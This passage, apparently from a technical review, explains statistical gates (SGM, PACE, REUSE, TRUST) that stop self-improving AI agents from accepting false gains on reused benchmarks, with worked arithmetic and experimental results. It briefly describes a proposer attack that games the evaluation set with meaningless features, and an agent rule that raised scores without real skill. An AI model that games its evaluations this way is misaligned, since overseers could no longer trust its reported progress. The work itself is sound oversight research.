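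The curves also show setbacks. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until an error in one of its tools made its score fall sharply in the last version. A team that saw only the final score would think the model had learned very little, but a team with the whole curve could go back to an earlier version.

Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the gain on held-out games divided by the cost of learning:

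plasticity = (later score − starting score) / learning cost

The cost covers playing the training games and revising the files, including revisions that fail the system's checks. If an agent gains 30 points for the first $100 and nothing from another $200, its plasticity is 300 points per $1,000 after the first $100 and 100 after the full $300. The main figure uses the cost of reaching 90% of the total rise on a fitted curve, to avoid penalizing agents for continuing after they stop improving. On the three board games combined, Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 and Fable 5 gained 57, although Fable 5 reached the highest level. These figures depend on what providers charge, and the ranking changes with the task. In NetHack, a long dungeon-exploration game, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420.

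Held-out chess games are also not fully separate from the training games, because they all start from the same position. After Sol lost a training game, it added a rule against playing one move in one exact position. The same position came up in a held-out game two versions later, and the rule prevented the mistake. The rule helped Sol win points without making it better at chess in general.

Singh and colleagues also didn't include an equal-budget control, an agent that spent the same amount revising its files without feedback from its games. In one run, Fable 5 began by writing a chess engine, a program that searches ahead for good moves, which it could have done before playing any games. It later changed the engine in response to specific mistakes, such as failing to win endgames when it was ahead. Comparing it with an agent that kept working on its engine without seeing any results would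 show how much the feedback added.

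## Accepting only real improvements: the REUSE statistical test

Wang and colleagues tested their evolved harness on new tasks after the search ended. A self-improvement loop has to decide during the search whether each proposed change is an improvement, and it usually reuses the same benchmark every time. A false promotion occurs when the loop accepts a candidate that is no better than the current version on the full range of tasks. REUSE, a method from 2026, limits the chance of any false promotion across an entire run.

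### Three ways to accept a false gain

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trace false promotions to picking the luckiest of several candidates, testing many times, and basing new candidates on earlier results on the same tasks.

Picking the highest-scoring candidate can inflate the measured gain within a single round, just as luck could inflate AIDE²'s highest grade over 99 rewrites. If eight rewrites are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and each measured gain has an independent error of about 3 points, the highest-scoring rewrite will look about 4 points better than the incumbent on average. Repeated testing also makes a false acceptance more likely. If each test has a 5% chance of accepting a useless candidate, 50 tests have a 92% chance of accepting at least one.

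Both problems would exist even if every round used new tasks. Reusing tasks adds a third problem, because the proposer (the model that suggests changes) learns which changes raise the score on those particular tasks. Ordinary significance tests then no longer apply, because they assume the test data did not influence the candidate.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how far this can go in a machine-learning competition where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a leaderboard. A participant submits many sets of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each kept set agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these slight advantages. With 4,000 questions, 1,000 random submissions would raise the score to about 61%, by a rough calculation. On new questions,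 the vote would still be right only half the time.

An agent that keeps every small rise in its score could do something similar without trying to. The problem may often be smaller in practice, since Blum and Hardt also analyzed a real Kaggle competition, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting to the leaderboard.

### Revealing less about the test set

One remedy is to give developers less information each time they use a test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout, a hidden test set that developers can consult many times. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a version's average score on the hidden set with its score on data the developers can study freely. If the two are close, it returns the score on the open data, so the developers learn only that their result holds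 up. If the gap is larger than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, it stops answering altogether.

Suppose the threshold is about 3 points and an agent passes 82% of the open tasks. If it passes 81% of the hidden ones, the algorithm returns 82%. If it passes only 71%, the algorithm might return 70.4%. The noise limits how much any single hidden task affects the answer, which makes it hard to tune an agent to particular tasks.

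Dwork and colleagues also give a simpler argument, which REUSE later develops. Ten yes-or-no answers can form at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different sequences. If each sequence leads the developer to one next version, there are at most 1,024 possible next versions. If a test has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance of wrongly passing any particular version, the chance that it would wrongly pass at least one of them is at most 1,024 in 100,000, or about 1%.

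Blum and Hardt use a similar count for leaderboards. Their algorithm, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of 1 percentage point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions the participant makes. For k submissions and n questions, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows far more slowly with k.

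### Gates for self-improving agents

Two later methods apply statistical tests directly to the choice between an incumbent and a candidate. A Gödel machine needs a proof before it rewrites itself. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (SGM; Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces that proof with a statistical test. SGM sets an error budget for the whole run, for example 5%, and allots part of it to each test. The kth test might get 0.05/(k(k+1)), which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.8% for the second and 0.05% for the tenth. These amounts never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of any false promotion during the run is at most 5%.

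This guarantee holds only if each test is valid despite everything that influenced the candidate. Wu and colleagues meet that condition by using fresh test data, or by drawing new random samples from a fixed pool after the candidate is final. With a fixed pool, the guarantee covers only performance on that pool.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) instead limits the error for each candidate, using a test that works like a series of bets. The gate starts with 1 unit of money and bets half of what it has on every task where the candidate and the incumbent get different results. The money grows by half if the candidate wins and shrinks by half if it loses. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair at best, so the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The gate accepts the candidate once the money reaches that level. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are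 ten wins with one early loss. Because the 5% limit holds at every point, the gate can stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small language models whose prompts another model revised over many rounds. For school mathematics, every decision reused the same 40 problems. In a setup with no large improvement to find, a greedy gate, which accepts any change that raises the score, made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on a separate set of problems. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. In another setup, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, and PACE accepted only the change that removed it.

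PACE limits the chance of a false promotion for each candidate separately, so in a run with 1,600 useless candidates, a 5% limit would allow 80 false promotions on average. The proof also doesn't cover how later candidates adapt to the reused problems, and ZayxShawn relies on experiments for that.

### How REUSE decides

REUSE combines an error budget for the whole run with a strict limit on feedback. The evaluation set stays the same throughout. In each round, the proposer suggests K candidates, and the gate compares each one with the incumbent on the same tasks. The proposer then learns only which candidate, if any, the gate accepted. It gets no scores, traces or lists of failed tasks from the evaluation set, but it can study a separate development set without restriction.

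As in the shop's paired comparison, only disagreements count: n₊ tasks that only the candidate passes and n₋ that only the incumbent passes, or M = n₊ + n₋ in total. If the candidate is no better, it wins each disagreement with a probability of at most one half. The chance of at least n₊ wins is therefore at most

π = P( Bin(M, ½) ≥ n₊ )

where Bin(M, ½) is the number of heads in M tosses of a fair coin. Statisticians call this a sign test. If the online shop's candidate gains 8 tasks and loses 3, π is about 11%. That is half of the 23% calculated earlier for the same split, because the gate counts only splits in the candidate's favor.

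The gate compares π with a share of the error budget. Let α be the allowed chance of any false promotion in the whole run. In round t, after p promotions, each candidate gets the budget

δ = α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

Here C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the t−1 earlier rounds ended in a promotion. In the standard version, the gate accepts a candidate if π is at most δ/2. The other half of δ is reserved for a lower bound on the size of the gain. If several candidates pass, the gate promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

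### Why the guarantee follows

Sun and colleagues rely on two assumptions. First, the evaluation tasks must be a random sample of the tasks that matter, and must be independent of the starting agent, the development data and the proposer's random choices. Second, the evaluation set must influence the search only through the gate's decisions.

If the starting agent, the development data and the random choices are fixed, each possible sequence of gate decisions leads to one incumbent and one set of candidates. With two candidates per round, for example, the gate can accept A, B or neither in the first round, so only three sets of candidates are possible in the second. The evaluation tasks affect only which of these sets the gate tests. In principle, someone could list all the possible sets before looking at the evaluation tasks, so the sign test is valid for each one.

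There are C(t−1, p) × K^p possible histories with p promotions before round t, and each leads to K comparisons. If every comparison has an error of at most δ, their combined error is at most

C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) × δ = α / [ t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) ]

The fractions 1/(t(t+1)) add up to 1 over all rounds (1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + …), and so do the fractions for p. The error probabilities of all possible comparisons therefore add up to at most α. The actual run makes only some of these comparisons, so its chance of containing a false promotion is also at most α.

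The assumptions exclude some common practices. If the starting model was trained on the benchmark, the evaluation tasks are not independent of the model. If the proposer reads traces of failed evaluation tasks, as in many harness-editing systems, it gets far more information than the gate's decision. A team that wants its proposer to learn from failures needs separate development tasks.

### The price of the guarantee

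With an overall error of 0.05 and eight candidates per round, δ in round 1 is 0.05 / (2 × 2 × 8), or about 0.0016, so the sign test has a threshold of about 0.0008. A candidate that never loses a disagreement needs 11 wins to pass.

By round 50, after three promotions, there are 18,424 ways to place the promotions among the earlier rounds. With eight candidates each time, that makes about 75 million possible comparisons. The threshold falls to about 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a candidate needs at least 48 wins without a loss.

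Sun and colleagues also derive the smallest true gain that the gate can reliably detect:

Δ_min = √( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n )

where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree. The formula is an approximation for large test sets.

| Point in the run | Wins needed without a loss | Detectable gain with 10,000 tasks and 5% disagreement | Detectable gain with 200 tasks and 20% disagreement |
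|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 11 | 0.8 points | 12 points |
| Round 50, after three promotions | 48 | 1.8 points | 26 points |

A gain of 26 points is impossible in the last case, because a candidate that differs from the incumbent on 20% of tasks can be at most 20 points better. With 200 tasks, there would be about 40 disagreements on average, fewer than the 48 wins needed to pass. A candidate that won every disagreement would pass only about one time in ten, when the sample happened to contain at least 48 of them. On the 34 held-out tasks that Wang and colleagues used, no candidate could pass at this point.

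To detect a 5-point gain with 20% disagreement, the gate would need about 1,100 tasks in round 1 and 5,200 in round 50. Many agent benchmarks have a hundred tasks or fewer. A team with such a benchmark could run REUSE for 50 rounds and never make a false promotion, but only because the gate would hardly ever accept any change.

Testing less often makes the gate much more usable. If the loop picks one candidate with development data and submits only that one, K becomes 1 and t counts submissions instead of rounds. For the fourth submission, after three promotions, the threshold is about 0.00006, and 14 wins without a loss are enough. Suppose a team has 100 tasks, and the results of the two versions being compared differ on 20 of them. The first submission passes with 16 wins and 4 losses, a measured gain of 12 points. The fourth, again after three promotions, needs 19 wins and 1 loss. The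 gate could work for a team that tests a few large changes, but not for one that improves a prompt in small steps.

Some of this strictness is necessary if the gate has to withstand any proposer. Sun and colleagues describe an attack in which the proposer attaches a meaningless feature to each small but real improvement. It learns from the promotions which meaningless features happen to raise the score on the evaluation set, then combines them in a candidate with no real gain. They prove that, for a class of gates that compare a test statistic with a threshold, the threshold must rise with the number of promotions at roughly the rate REUSE uses, or such an attack will eventually succeed. An ordinary agent is unlikely to search this way, so the rule may be stricter than most loops need.

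### The experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on tabular classification. A program had to predict whether a patch of land had one particular type of forest cover, using measurements such as elevation and soil type. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. The gates used an evaluation set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers then measured every promotion on 50,000 other examples that no method had used, and counted it as false if accuracy did not rise.

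They compared REUSE with seven other rules. Five had no statistical test and accepted the candidate with the largest measured gain. These five differed in which earlier version the proposer edited next, or in how much of the search history it saw. The "PACE-style" rule replaced the bets with a conventional test at the 5% level for every candidate. The "Bonferroni-style" rule, based on SGM, divided the 5% equally among the 1,600 possible comparisons in a run. Each table cell gives the results with 2,000 and then 10,000 examples, each over 30 runs.

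| Rule | Final gain in accuracy (points) | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K, edits the incumbent | 7.04 / 7.19 | 13.0 / 14.2 | 75 / 71 |
| SICA-style, also sees the best earlier versions | 6.36 / 6.56 | 12.3 / 12.5 | 72 / 62 |
| DGM-style, edits versions from an archive | 3.89 / 4.03 | 6.4 / 7.2 | 34 / 18 |
| Elite, edits one of the four best versions | 6.72 / 6.85 | 14.3 / 13.7 | 89 / 59 |
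| Niche-elite, edits the best of a random group | 6.46 / 6.37 | 12.3 / 12.4 | 71 / 44 |
| PACE-style | 6.45 / 7.23 | 6.4 / 8.1 | 4 / 3 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2.35 / 6.90 | 1.3 / 6.5 | 0 / 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 / 7.19 | 3.2 / 5.9 | 0 / 0 |

With 2,000 examples, 19% of best-of-K's promotions were false, as were 21% of Elite's, the highest share. None of REUSE's 274 promotions across both sizes was false. In new runs, Sun and colleagues tried 11 ways of dividing the error budget, and none of the 317 promotions was false.

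The Bonferroni-style rule also made no false promotions, even though it doesn't correct for candidates adapting to the evaluation set. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that REUSE's correction for this adaptation was necessary. The correction might matter more with a smaller evaluation set or a proposer that is better at exploiting the scores.

### Why the final scores were the same

REUSE made no false promotions, yet its final accuracy only matched best-of-K's. One reason is that a false promotion usually replaced the incumbent with a version that was about as good or slightly worse. The largest drop from any of best-of-K's promotions was 0.89 points, and most of its other promotions were real gains that could make up for such losses.

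REUSE also made fewer promotions, but each brought a larger gain. With 2,000 examples, a promotion gained about 2.2 points on average, compared with about 0.5 for best-of-K. REUSE's proposer revised a draft using 20,000 development examples, and the gate tested the draft only after it looked clearly better on those examples. In follow-up runs with the same settings, the gate tested about four drafts per run, so the thresholds stayed far less strict than in the round 50 example.

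The drafts probably explain much of REUSE's lead over the Bonferroni-style rule. In another version of REUSE, the proposer edited the incumbent directly and the gate tested one candidate in every round. That version also made no false promotions, but with 2,000 examples it accepted only one change per run, close to the Bonferroni-style rule's 1.3. The main comparison therefore varies both the search method and the gate.

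Most searches also seem to have hit a limit. No run of the seven other rules gained more than 7.44 points, and many ended with identical gains, such as 7.24. Four of REUSE's 30 runs with 2,000 examples gained between 9.67 and 10.80 points, while the other 26 averaged about 6.5. REUSE's tie with best-of-K therefore depends on those four runs.

A smaller experiment isolated the effect of the sign test. Sun and colleagues weakened the screening by using only 500 development examples and a lower submission threshold. Over ten runs, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that offered no real gain. Without the sign test, the same loop made six false promotions. Final accuracy was again similar with and without the test.

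The sign test may still be worthwhile when each accepted version goes to customers, because they would use any worse version until the loop recovered. REUSE also produces two lower bounds on total progress from the evaluation set alone. With 2,000 examples, the tighter one averaged 3.1 points, compared with an actual gain of 7.0. Both bounds were below the actual gain in all 60 runs, so a team could use them to report progress it can be confident is real.

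### From classification to agents

Each candidate in this experiment was a list of classifier settings, and scoring it on 10,000 examples took little computation. Multi-step agent work is much more expensive. Attempts on the public agent leaderboard mentioned earlier cost a little under $2 on average, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $18,000 for a single candidate. Even equally good versions also disagree because results vary between runs.

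Sun and colleagues report no test of REUSE on such work, but a later study, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), compared other gates on agent harnesses. It used question-answering and programming tasks, with 200 validation tasks for the gates and 300 test tasks to measure real gains. Each gate was run 30 times across six combinations of benchmark and model. As the arithmetic for small benchmarks predicts, one gate based on SGM never accepted a change, and another accepted three in all its runs.

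On average, about 46% of the many changes the greedy gate accepted did not improve the test score. Some changes may be misclassified, because 300 tasks are too few to distinguish a small gain from a small loss. Agents using the greedy gate still gained 23.6 points on average, slightly more than the 22.4 with PACE. However, their scores at some point fell an average of 5.0 points below an earlier peak, so false promotions seem to have done more damage here than in the classification experiment.

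Gao and colleagues propose a gate called TRUST with a weaker guarantee than REUSE. It limits the expected share of bad changes among all accepted changes. In the main experiment, the limit was 30%, and a change counted as bad if it lowered performance by 10 points or more. Only 2.8% of accepted changes failed to improve the test score, and the average gain was 24.8 points. TRUST also corrects for reused tasks, but the team has to choose the strength of that correction, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating it from the data. If the correction is too weak, the guarantee may not hold.
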